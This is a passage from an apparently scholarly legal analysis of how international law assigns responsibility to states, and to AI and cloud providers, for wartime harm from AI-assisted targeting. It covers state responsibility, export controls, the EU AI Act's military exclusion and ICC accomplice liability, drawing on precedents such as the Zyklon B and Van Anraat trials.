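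The last difficulty, which Goussac and Liivoja consider the most fundamental, is that a review applies existing law to a product and cannot create standards that states have not agreed on. Better testing would not remove this difficulty. Reviewers in Canberra and Washington could examine the same ranking tool, with the same failure rates, and disagree about whether an officer's 20-second glance is enough, because governments have not agreed on what it means to do everything feasible to verify a target when the list has 37,000 names.

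## Duties of the states that use, host or supply the technology

International law places several duties on states, including weapons reviews, that affect providers only indirectly. If an army bombs a clinic because a model confused two addresses, no international court can order the model's maker to pay, since the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states and the International Criminal Court tries only individuals. Other governments can hold the army's state responsible, and they can argue that the states where the maker has its offices and servers should have controlled the maker. Most of the rules for such claims are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law.

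### The state whose army uses the software

A state is responsible for an act that breaches one of its international obligations and is legally attributable to it, meaning that the act counts as the state's own. Anything soldiers do in their official capacity is attributable to their state. According to Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, the use of AI changes neither condition. It is no defence that a private company wrote the software.

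International law attributes human conduct to states. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that an officer who approves hundreds of machine-made target nominations without any real means of judging them may contribute so little that there is hardly any conduct to attribute. She still finds no gap in state responsibility, because the people who chose the system and decided where to use it are also state officials. For a targeting list, the law does not seem to require looking beyond the approving officer, because an officer who orders a strike has acted, however briefly he thought about it.

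A state can breach its obligations when it buys a system, before anyone is hurt. According to Boutin, a ministry that buys a target-ranking tool must test it and diligently seek information from the company that made it. Neither trade secrecy nor wilful blindness excuses a failure to do so. This is one of the few points at which the state's duty would require it to demand something from the provider, such as error rates in a particular dialect.

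State responsibility generally requires no guilty mind. The United States could therefore be responsible for the strike on the school in Minab even if it was an honest mistake, provided its officers skipped a feasible check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that an army cannot use lack of time as a defence when it created the time pressure itself by choosing a faster method. No international court has ruled on this point for AI-assisted targeting, but the argument is a natural reading of a duty to do everything feasible.

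A state responsible for a violation must stop it, offer guarantees that it will not happen again, and repair the harm. Zigane explains that any state may invoke the responsibility of a state that breaks the basic rules of IHL, because those rules protect the international community as a whole. Iran can demand compensation for Minab, but it has no obvious court in which to claim it. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, and in 2019 it ended the treaty of friendship under which Iran had sued it.

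The 2001 Articles do not require the supplier to contribute to compensation. A government that paid compensation could try to recover the money from the supplier, but only if their contract or national law allowed it.

### When a contractor's act becomes the state's

For most strikes, the officers' own acts are enough to make the state responsible. Attributing a company's conduct to the state matters when the company itself commits the wrongful act, and the Articles allow this under two narrow tests.

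Article 5 applies to a company when it exercises governmental authority that national law has given it. The Commission's examples include private firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Article 8 applies to anyone who in fact carries out the conduct in question on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Courts have argued most about the word "control". In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their violations, because it did not have effective control of the operations in which they committed them. In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control, which a state could meet by, for example, helping to plan and coordinate a group's military actions. Zigane prefers the looser test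 for AI because opaque software makes it hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But that test is unlikely to help attribute a software company's conduct to a state, because the tribunal devised it for organised armed groups and still looked for specific instructions in the case of private individuals, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in 2007 as a test of state responsibility.

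An integrator's engineer might lower the confidence score at which a targeting tool nominates farm sheds as targets. If an officer tells him to set the score at 0.6, he is following the state's instructions, and the change is the state's act. If the officer only complains that the tool is missing launchers and leaves the remedy to the company, attribution to the state is doubtful, because the army is paying for a result, as any customer does, without directing how the engineer achieves it. If the company lowers the score for all its customers in a routine update, the change is the company's own act.

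In all three versions the army is still responsible for the strikes it orders. The difference would matter more if the engineer caused the harm directly, for instance by disabling a hospital's network during a cyber operation that the ministry had requested. Article 5 could also apply to a contractor who decides which buildings go on a target list, since choosing whom to attack is clearly a governmental function. But the state's law must have given the contractor that authority, and an ordinary support contract is weak evidence that it did. The Montreux Document of 2008, in which governments restated the law on private military companies, uses the same tests and adds that hiring a company does not by itself make a state responsible.

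The conduct of the provider that trained the model is even harder to attribute to a state. Its choices of data and safeguards are its own, even if an army is among its customers. There could be exceptions. Each adjustment that Google makes to its safety filters at the Pentagon's request would be an act on the instructions of the United States. If the US government had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to train a model without the company's two restrictions, the training would probably also have been an act of the United States. But neither act would normally breach international law on its own, so attributing it to the United States would achieve little.

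Attributing a company's conduct to the state does not relieve the company of any liability of its own. Some companies may even want this attribution, because a firm that acted for a government can sometimes share the government's protection from lawsuits.

### Common Article 1 and other people's wars

Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Convention in all circumstances. Every state is a party to the Conventions, so the article binds the United States and Israel, which are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Governments agree that a state must ensure that its own forces respect the Conventions. They disagree about whether it must also act when a foreign army violates them, which matters to companies that sell to foreign armies.

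The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention holds that a state outside the conflict may not encourage or assist violations, and must do what it reasonably can to prevent and end them. On this reading, the state has a duty of effort that grows with its influence. An ally that supplies the bombs has to do more than a distant country with no dealings with either side.

The International Court of Justice has supported the wider reading. In 2024, Nicaragua asked it to halt Germany's arms exports to Israel. The court declined to order emergency measures, but it wrote that Common Article 1 binds every party to the Conventions, including those not party to the conflict, and reminded all states of their obligations on arms transfers to warring parties.

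The United States, home to the largest Western providers, rejects this reading. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that it did not share such an "expansive interpretation", although it promotes its partners' compliance as a matter of policy. Supporters of this position point out that the negotiators in 1949 talked mainly about securing respect within each country, including in civil wars. They also doubt that states would have accepted, in four words, an open-ended duty to police everyone else's conflicts. Defenders of the ICRC's wider view rely on the phrase "in all circumstances" and on later practice, including a 1968 UN conference resolution. The wider view has stronger judicial support.

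The scope of the promise is a second difficulty. Each Convention refers to respect for "the present Convention", and the 1949 texts contain few rules on choosing targets apart from the protection of hospitals and similar sites. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are in Additional Protocol I, which contains a similar promise, but the United States and Israel are not parties to it. The ICRC argues that customary law extends the duty to the whole of IHL, but a government that reads Common Article 1 narrowly is unlikely to agree.

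The Conventions also oblige states to enact criminal penalties for the gravest violations and to suppress all other breaches. Under the second duty, a government that shares the ICRC's view of company staff could penalise them for breaches short of a war crime. A later section covers prosecution by national authorities.

### Using Common Article 1 to govern suppliers

In *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026), Roscini argues that states should use the provision while companies are still designing their products. He treats "ensure respect" as a duty of due diligence. On this view, a state need not guarantee that violations never happen, but it must take all reasonable measures, from design to use in the field, to prevent those it can foresee.

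He derives several measures for technology companies from this. Legislation should require the designers and developers of military AI to assess their products against IHL and to deal with foreseeable problems such as inaccurate training data. Procurement contracts should require suppliers to show that their systems have been tested and legally reviewed, and will continue to be monitored in service. Developers should have to tell military users where a system is unreliable. Before authorising an export, the state should assess whether there is a foreseeable risk that the buyer will use the technology to violate IHL.

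Roscini bases most of his argument on a state's duty towards people and companies within its own jurisdiction, so he does not have to settle the dispute over states' duties in foreign wars. His argument is strongest when the customer is the state's own army, because the state must secure its soldiers' compliance with the law, and regulating what suppliers provide to them is an obvious way to do that.

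The same dispute arises when the customer is a foreign army. A state's duty to make companies respect IHL does little if a software supplier normally has few IHL obligations it could breach. Roscini avoids this problem by writing of companies that "contribute to" violations, but the violations would then be the foreign army's, and the United States says the article does not require states to stop those.

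The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause only stops suppliers from imposing conditions on the state, so it is compatible with his proposal that the state impose conditions on its suppliers. But the clause does not secure the testing and information he has in mind, which would need separate terms.

Because the proposal addresses developers of "military AI", it may miss a company whose general-purpose model becomes military only when an integrator builds it into a targeting screen. Legislators could instead attach the duty to the sale, requiring a provider to carry out an IHL assessment once it knowingly supplies a defence ministry or approves an integrator that does. That would cover Anthropic, through its arrangement with Palantir, but not a company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

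### Helping another state to break the law

Article 16 of the 2001 Articles makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit an act that would be wrongful for either state to commit. Zigane, following the Commission's commentary, adds that the helping state must have intended its aid to facilitate the act, and that the aid must have facilitated it.

She thinks US aid to Israel appears to meet these conditions. The US knew of violations in Gaza from official reports, including UN ones, and its aid contributes significantly to Israeli operations. Her evidence on knowledge is stronger than her evidence on purpose, because a state can want an ally to win a war without wanting it to break the law. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, and lawyers dispute how much weight to give the commentary's additional requirement of purpose. If that requirement applies strictly, hardly any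 arms supplier will ever be responsible under the article.

Boutin writes that Article 16 requires actual knowledge, while under Common Article 1 it is enough that the state should have known. In her example, a state sends a partner AI-generated lists of targets to verify. If the partner attacks without proper checks, the supplying state becomes responsible once it learns of this, such as when the same mistakes recur.

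Both rules apply to governments, so a sale by Microsoft to the Israeli defence ministry is not US assistance merely because Microsoft is American. Assistance requires some act by the state, such as paying for the service, licensing it or handing over the model. Allowing a private sale would hardly count as aid under Article 16, but it could breach Common Article 1 on the ICRC's reading if the government had the power to stop the sale and good reason to expect violations.

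The state that hosts the servers has a separate duty. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Nothing public suggests that the Dutch government knew the Israeli unit was storing recordings on Azure servers in the Netherlands until the Guardian reported it, and the unit apparently moved them days later. A host government, like the cloud company, may therefore learn what the servers hold too late to act. Even if the government knew, it would be hard to show that storing the recordings was itself contrary to another state's rights, rather than a step towards an act that was.

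The older law of neutrality requires less of host and home states. Under a Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral state need not stop private companies from exporting arms to a warring party, or from letting it use their telegraph and telephone cables, provided that any restrictions apply equally to both sides. Cloud storage resembles a cable in some ways, but cloud services can also search and translate messages rather than only carry them. Supporters of the wider reading of Common Article 1 would say that a neutral state loses this freedom when it can foresee violations.

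Zigane lists suspending exports and restricting access to digital infrastructure among the measures open to states that are not themselves victims of a violation. The 2001 Articles do not settle how far these states may go when a measure would otherwise breach their own obligations, but regulating a data centre on their own territory usually breaches none. Zigane says alliances and the economic value of the arms trade make states reluctant to use such measures.

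### Arms-transfer and export controls

Export controls are a home state's most direct tool, because a company that exports a controlled item without a licence commits an offence. Governments wrote most of these rules for physical goods, and the rules apply unevenly to model weights, remote access to a model and rented computing power.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, has the clearest link to IHL. Article 6 forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows that the recipient would use the items to commit war crimes. Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk of serious violations before it allows other exports. The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks to rifles, and also ammunition and certain parts and components. According to Boutin, AI that can be used in weapons systems arguably falls under the rules on components.

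That is plausible for a vision model that steers a missile. But the treaty covers components only when they are exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble the weapon, and a language model that summarises phone calls in a data centre is not part of a tank or a missile on any ordinary reading. The states that matter most here are also not parties to the treaty. Israel signed it but has not ratified it, and the United States, which had also signed, announced in 2019 that it would not join.

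Britain, which is a party, shows how shared supply complicates these rules. In September 2024 it suspended about 30 of some 350 arms licences for Israel because of the risk of serious IHL violations, but it kept allowing exports of F-35 fighter parts to an international pool that also supplies Israel. It argued that it could not exclude Israel without disrupting the whole fleet, and the High Court rejected a legal challenge in June 2025. A provider that serves many armies from one model could make a similar argument, although closing one customer's account is much easier than tracing a spare part.

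Under the European Union's controls on military equipment, one of its two sets of export controls, member states have agreed to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item in serious violations of IHL. The common list of military equipment includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence, so an integrator in Germany would need a licence to sell a targeting platform abroad. The maker of the general-purpose model inside the platform would not need this licence for the model alone, because the model is not specially designed for military use.

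The EU's second set of rules is its 2021 regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It covers physical goods and software sent electronically, but it works from a list of technical specifications that has not included ordinary language models. Some unlisted items are also covered. One provision applies to items for military use in countries under an arms embargo. Another applies to products specially designed for covert surveillance that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and IHL. The Azure case seems to involve that kind of use, but the provision does not cover rented storage because it is not specially designed for covert surveillance.

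In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons and related services, which include helping a foreign army to use a weapon. An American engineer who tunes a foreign army's munitions software may well need the department's permission. Commercial models and cloud services come under the Commerce Department. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule added the weights of the most powerful models to the Commerce Department's control list, except for weights that companies publish openly. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

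The Commerce Department's guidance has long treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export of the computers, so a foreign customer could remotely use a chip that the provider was not allowed to ship. Other rules partly fill this gap. Americans may not support military intelligence bodies in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Iran, regardless of the product. The department can also impose a licence requirement by letter to a single company, so the published lists do not show everything it controls.

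These American rules depend mainly on who the customer is and are meant chiefly to keep valuable technology from rivals. An ally's conduct in war seldom affects whether an ordinary cloud service needs a licence. The rules did not clearly require Microsoft to seek permission before renting storage to the Israeli defence ministry. To control such sales on humanitarian grounds, a government would have to treat access to a service as an export and add a test of IHL risk. It would still depend on the provider to learn what the customer was doing.

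### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI companies directly, but it does not apply to AI systems that a company sells or a customer uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private suppliers as well as armies. Without it, the Act could have supplied some of the duties that Roscini wants. According to the Act's preamble, the exclusion exists because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and because public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. As earlier sections showed, public international law places few duties on suppliers.

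The EU AI Act excludes AI systems only if they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that offers one general-purpose model to banks, hospitals and armies in Europe therefore remains subject to the Act as the model's provider. Since August 2025 it has had to document the model and, if the model is among the most powerful, assess and reduce systemic risks. Those duties do not require it to test how well the model ranks targets. A version built only for armed forces, as Claude Gov was for the US government, would be excluded. If a border police force later adopted a military image-recognition tool for ordinary policing, the Act would apply to that use.

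The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy has a similar gap. It obliges governments to address the conduct of private companies but leaves out national defence. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta cite both instruments as possible foundations for military rules. They object to treating military AI as a separate domain because it often runs on the same commercial models as civilian AI.

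### What governments have said about industry

The Netherlands and South Korea have brought military AI before the UN General Assembly each year since 2024. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the second, in 2025. The United Nations recorded the second vote as 167 to 5, with Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi also opposed. The US delegation objected that the text might lead towards a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

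The resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of its kind. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary pledges, but Russia opposed any binding measure and the meeting reached no agreement on what to do.

Joris and colleagues, two of whom work for the campaign group Privacy International, write that the official sessions dealt almost entirely with states' own obligations as users. Delegates said little about states' duty to regulate companies, including through procurement, and most large technology companies took no active part. Industry's role came up mainly in side events organised by campaigners. Human Rights Watch had asked governments beforehand to acknowledge that licensing, contracts and the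 role of private companies make it harder to establish who is accountable for violations. It also wanted a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

A parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. The summits have given industry more attention than the UN has. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an independent commission that the Dutch government set up, gives non-binding guidance to companies as well as states and recommends building in legal compliance from the earliest stage of development. Human Rights Watch criticises the summits' general language of "responsibility", which it fears will obscure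 duties that states already have.

On 30 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a third resolution on military AI with the support of 171 states. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. Governments could use that dialogue to discuss suppliers.

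ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Even a treaty on such weapons might not cover decision-support systems. Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared these companies with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, industries in which national regulators can refuse a licence.

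## Criminal liability for aiding and abetting

If an army commits a war crime with the help of a company's product, prosecutors may be able to charge people at the company with aiding and abetting it. A person who helps someone else commit a crime, with the mental state that the applicable law requires, is guilty as an accomplice. Courts have convicted men as accomplices to atrocities for selling a pesticide and a textile chemical. There is no known conviction for supplying an army with an AI model or cloud service, so courts would have to apply rules developed in cases about guns, gas and money.

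### Who the International Criminal Court can try

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has jurisdiction over war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, it can try an executive or an engineer but not the company that employs them. France proposed including companies, but the proposal failed in 1998, partly because many states did not hold companies criminally liable at home (Aksenova, 2021, *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law*). The ICC acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute, and a state with no law on corporate crime would always have been unable to prosecute companies.

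An executive's civilian job is no defence against criminal liability. *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court*, a post on the Rethinking SLIC blog, traces this principle to the trials of German industrialists after the Second World War. It adds that if ICC judges convicted an executive, they could not order the company to pay the victims.

It is still hard to convict an individual in a large firm. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, describes a "problem of many hands", in which programmers, managers, soldiers and politicians each contribute a little. A prosecutor has to find one person who both contributed to the crime and had the guilty state of mind, and cannot combine one employee's knowledge with another's actions. If an engineer with a security clearance knows what a unit is doing, and a vice-president without that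 knowledge renews the contract, it may be that neither is an accomplice.

The ICC has jurisdiction over a crime if it took place on a member state's territory or if the accused is a national of a member state. A non-member can also accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation in any country, as it did with Darfur in 2005. Sudan was not a member, and a militia leader argued that he could not have foreseen a trial in The Hague. The judges rejected his argument. Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* discusses the ruling.

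The United States, Israel and Iran are not members of the International Criminal Court. The court therefore cannot prosecute a war crime by American forces in Iran unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction or the Security Council refers the case, and the United States could veto a referral. The one exception is that the court could still try a national of a member state who helped, such as a British engineer.

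Palestine joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2015, and ICC judges ruled in 2021 that the court's territorial jurisdiction covers Gaza and the West Bank, which Israel disputes. Under that ruling, an American executive could in principle face charges over a crime in Gaza, even though the United States is not a member. The executive might have acted from an office in Seattle, but ICC judges held in a case about Myanmar that the court has jurisdiction if part of a crime occurs on a member's territory. They would probably base jurisdiction on where the strike took place, though no case against a supplier has tested this.

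In 2019 a group of campaign organisations asked the ICC's prosecutor to examine executives of German, Italian, Spanish, French and British companies that had supplied fighter jets and other equipment to the Saudi- and Emirati-led coalition fighting in Yemen. Yemen is not an ICC member, so the complaint relied on the executives' nationality for jurisdiction. No public charges have followed.

The court also has no police and depends on its member states to arrest suspects. US law restricts American cooperation with it, and since 2025 the United States has imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges and prosecutors. An American executive wanted in The Hague could stay at home, but would risk arrest on business trips to Europe.

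In December 2025 the prosecutor's office published a policy on crimes that people commit or facilitate by cyber means. The American Society of International Law describes it as the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to new technologies. GMA Network reported that the office wrote it was prepared to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". Chatham House (2026) makes the underlying legal point that a crime is the same whether the weapon was a gun or a computer.

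### The crime that somebody else commits

A supplier cannot be an accomplice unless somebody else committed a crime. Coco concludes that if a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians and no human had the required state of mind, there would be no crime, however much the developer had helped. With decision-support software, an officer makes the decision, so a crime is possible, but the prosecutor must prove the officer's intent and knowledge. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted those words to require near certainty.

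Bo (2024), in *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants*, shows how hard the knowledge test is to apply when software proposes the targets. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli intelligence staff checked a sample of the names that the Lavender software had marked, found 90 per cent of them accurate, and from then on treated its lists much like orders. An officer who knew about the other 10 per cent would not know that any particular target was a civilian, because each name was probably right. But if he approved fifty names and the errors were independent, the chance that all fifty were right is about half of one per cent, so he could be practically certain that some of those people were civilians.

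Proof that an officer expected some errors may not be enough to convict, because the crime consists of directing an attack against civilians, and such an officer is still aiming at fighters. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the officer had stopped trying to distinguish fighters from civilians. Bo points out that ICC judges in two Congolese cases treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo also thinks it unlikely that an officer who knew the error rate could credibly plead an honest mistake. The ICC has not yet answered any of these questions for AI.

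*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) explains that an accident involving AI falls outside the definitions of war crimes when nobody had intent or knowledge.

A supplier who deceives military officers can be guilty of a war crime even when the officers are not. Suppose an engineer secretly alters a targeting tool so that it labels a school as a barracks, and officers who have made every check bomb the school in good faith. The officers have committed no crime, but the Rome Statute also punishes a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is guilty. The engineer would be a perpetrator, so the prosecutor would not need the law on aiding and abetting.

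Evidence is a further problem. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, warn that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system worked at the critical moment if it has changed since. This is less of a problem for a model like the Pentagon's Claude, because each version stays fixed. Investigators could put the same question to the same version if someone had kept that version, the officer's prompt and the records that the integrator's software had added. As with the strike on Minab, a case against a provider would thus depend on evidence from the armed force whose officers were under suspicion.

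### How much help is enough

The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda convicted accomplices only if their help had a substantial effect on the crime. The help could come long before the crime and from far away, and the accomplice did not need an agreement with the perpetrator. Coco accepts that a developer could meet this test even if other people deployed the weapon much later.

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" in a crime, including by providing the means for it. It does not say that the help must be "substantial", and judges and scholars have disagreed about whether to require this. The ICC most recently addressed the question in July 2025, when it sentenced Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona to 12 years in prison. Ngaïssona had financed, supplied and politically represented the Anti-Balaka, a militia that attacked Muslims in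 the Central African Republic. *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (Heinze, 2025) reports that the judges required no causal link between his help and the crimes and no minimum amount of help. Heinze objects that assistance becomes vague without some threshold, such as a requirement that the help increased the risk of the crime.

A cloud service that stored the phone calls officers used to choose their victims would easily count as assistance under the ICC's test. It would probably also count under the Yugoslavia tribunal's stricter test, if the officers actually relied on those calls. A chatbot that corrected the spelling in an officer's report would fail the tribunal's test but arguably pass the ICC's, so a provider's main protection at the ICC is the mental standard.

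### Purpose, common purpose and knowledge

Under Article 25(3)(c), the accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Most ICC decisions have given those words their ordinary meaning. In the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, a Rwandan rebel official, the judges held that knowledge is not enough. On this reading, a supplier who knows that a customer will kill prisoners but sells to him purely for the money does not satisfy Article 25(3)(c).

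The ICC loosened the purpose requirement in 2016, when it tried the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates for bribing witnesses. The trial judges wrote that the requirement relates to the accomplice's own act of helping and not to the main offence. An accomplice would then have to mean to help, but would only need to know that the crime would occur in the ordinary course of events. Ventura (2020) concludes that the trial judgment brought clarity. Rethinking SLIC argues that it made the requirement meaningless, because nearly everyone who ships weapons does so intentionally, and that the judges gave no legal reasons. According to Heinze, the judges who convicted Ngaïssona nonetheless followed the 2016 approach. If the ICC keeps to it, the purpose standard will protect suppliers much less than its wording suggests.

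Hassan and Osman (2023), in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility Under the Rome Statute*, conclude that people who provide the means for crimes with autonomous weapons are highly likely to be responsible under Article 25(3)(c). This conclusion gives too little attention to the mental standard, because the article covers providing the means only when it is done for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

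Under Article 25(3)(d), prosecutors can also charge a person who in any other way contributes to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. The ICC used this rule in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, a militia leader who had coordinated weapons and supplies for the fighters who massacred villagers at Bogoro in eastern Congo.

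This may be the provision in the Statute that poses the greatest legal risk to technology companies. Rethinking SLIC predicts that prosecutors will always rely on it against suppliers because it requires less. Coco's example is a supplier who maintains an AI system for a client, knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes.

Common-purpose liability requires a group with a criminal purpose. An army at war is not such a group merely because some of its soldiers commit crimes, so the prosecutor must identify particular people, such as a brigade's commanders, who had agreed on something criminal. The prosecutor's office reportedly thinks this form of liability suits accessories to cyber-enabled crimes especially well. Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out* finds the factual and legal basis for that view unclear, and notes that the policy mentions only one situation, in which cyber operators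 help military units.

The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a knowledge standard that did not require the existence of a group. An accomplice had to know that his acts assisted the crime and to be aware of its essential elements, including the perpetrator's state of mind, but he did not have to share the perpetrator's aims. He also did not have to know exactly which crime would be committed, as long as he was aware that one of several probably would be and one of them was. The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied the knowledge standard to Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had sent arms and ammunition to rebels in Sierra Leone, and sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Both courts treated the standard as customary law, so a national court that applies custom may follow them rather than the Rome Statute.

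### The dispute over "specific direction"

In February 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges briefly gave suppliers a much stronger defence. Momčilo Perišić had been chief of staff of the Yugoslav army while it provided soldiers, weapons and logistics to the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and carried out the massacre at Srebrenica. A trial court had sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The appeals judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not shown that he had specifically directed the aid towards crimes. They reasoned that the Bosnian Serb army was also fighting an ordinary war, and that someone who helps a war effort from a distance does not necessarily help the crimes committed in it.

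In September 2013 the Sierra Leone court's appeals judges refused to apply the specific direction requirement to Taylor, finding no basis for it in customary law. In January 2014 a different bench of the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeals chamber rejected it in the Šainović case. In 2015 the chamber ordered a retrial of two Serbian security officials whom a trial court had acquitted because it found the requirement unmet.

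If the specific direction requirement had survived, it would have protected nearly every provider of a general-purpose model, because a product that does the same thing for a bank, a hospital and a brigade is hard to describe as directed at the brigade's crimes. The concern behind the requirement remains, since governments send aid to allies whose forces commit some crimes, and a standard of knowledge alone seems to make the officials who approve that aid accomplices. The tribunals answer that the help must still have a substantial effect on the crimes themselves, which excludes much general support. That test works tolerably well for arms and ammunition but is harder to apply to a data centre, where the same servers process both payrolls and target lists.

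### Zyklon B and the Iraqi mustard gas

Two criminal trials dealt with sellers whose goods had an ordinary use. Zyklon B was a pesticide that released hydrogen cyanide, and customers bought it to fumigate ships, warehouses and barracks. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that distributed the gas and trained people to use it against lice. The charge was that they had supplied it for the killing of Allied nationals in concentration camps, "well knowing" that the SS would use it that way.

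Bruno Tesch owned the firm. A former bookkeeper testified to seeing a travel report in which Tesch described advising officials to kill people with gas, by the same method the firm used on vermin. Tesch denied it. Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, ran the business during Tesch's frequent absences. There was no comparable direct evidence against Weinbacher, but he had access to the firm's files and saw how much gas was going to Auschwitz. Joachim Drosihn was a technician who carried out fumigations.

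The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were hanged, and acquitted Drosihn. British military courts did not give reasoned judgments, so the best guide to the court's reasoning is the advice the panel received from its legal adviser, the judge advocate. He told the members that they had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew what it was for. He added that Drosihn, a technician, could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries.

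The trial established that a product's legitimate uses do not protect a seller who knows of its criminal use. Drosihn's acquittal may also protect some junior staff, such as a support engineer who learns from a newspaper what a cloud customer is doing and has no say over the contract. The comparison does not hold for an engineer whose own work contributes to the crime.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Factories use the chemical to dye textiles and make ink, and one further step turns it into mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's forces dropped mustard gas on Iranian troops and Kurdish towns and villages. A court in The Hague convicted Van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005 and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. In 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut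 the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq a chemical used to make mustard gas, argued that he had thought it was for textiles. The judges did not believe him, because the quantities made little sense for Iraq's textile industry, the press had reported Iraq's use of chemical weapons, and he had tried to hide where the shipments were going. The appeal court found that he had been aware that Iraq would use the gas in the ordinary course of events. The courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier can therefore be an accomplice to some of a customer's crimes and not to others.

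The two trials are of limited help to a prosecutor of an AI provider because finding targets, unlike gassing prisoners, is not always criminal. Mustard gas was also already illegal in war, so anyone who knew that the chemical would become mustard gas and that Iraq would use it knew enough to be liable. A company may know that an army uses its model to choose targets and still have no reason to think that any particular attack is a crime. To repeat the reasoning in Van Anraat's case, a prosecutor would have to prove that the provider knew the army was using the model for unlawful attacks, not just that it was using the model in a war.

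Quantity is also weaker evidence in a case about cloud services than it was in the Dutch case about chemicals. A textile mill needs only so much thiodiglycol, but there is no natural limit on how many phone calls a spy agency may lawfully store, and a rise in usage during a war is normal. The attention to evasion in the Dutch case remains useful. False customer names, oddly split invoices or a request that staff stop writing things down would matter just as much in a cloud case.

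### Three invented providers

Suppose a brigade is fighting rebels, and a court has found that its commanders agreed to bomb the homes of one ethnic group to drive the survivors out. That finding establishes both the crime and the criminal group. Three companies supplied the brigade.

A model company sells access to a language model to anyone with a payment card. A clerk at a brigade used it to translate village registers, and the commanders picked houses from them. The account looked like thousands of others, and nobody had warned the company about it.

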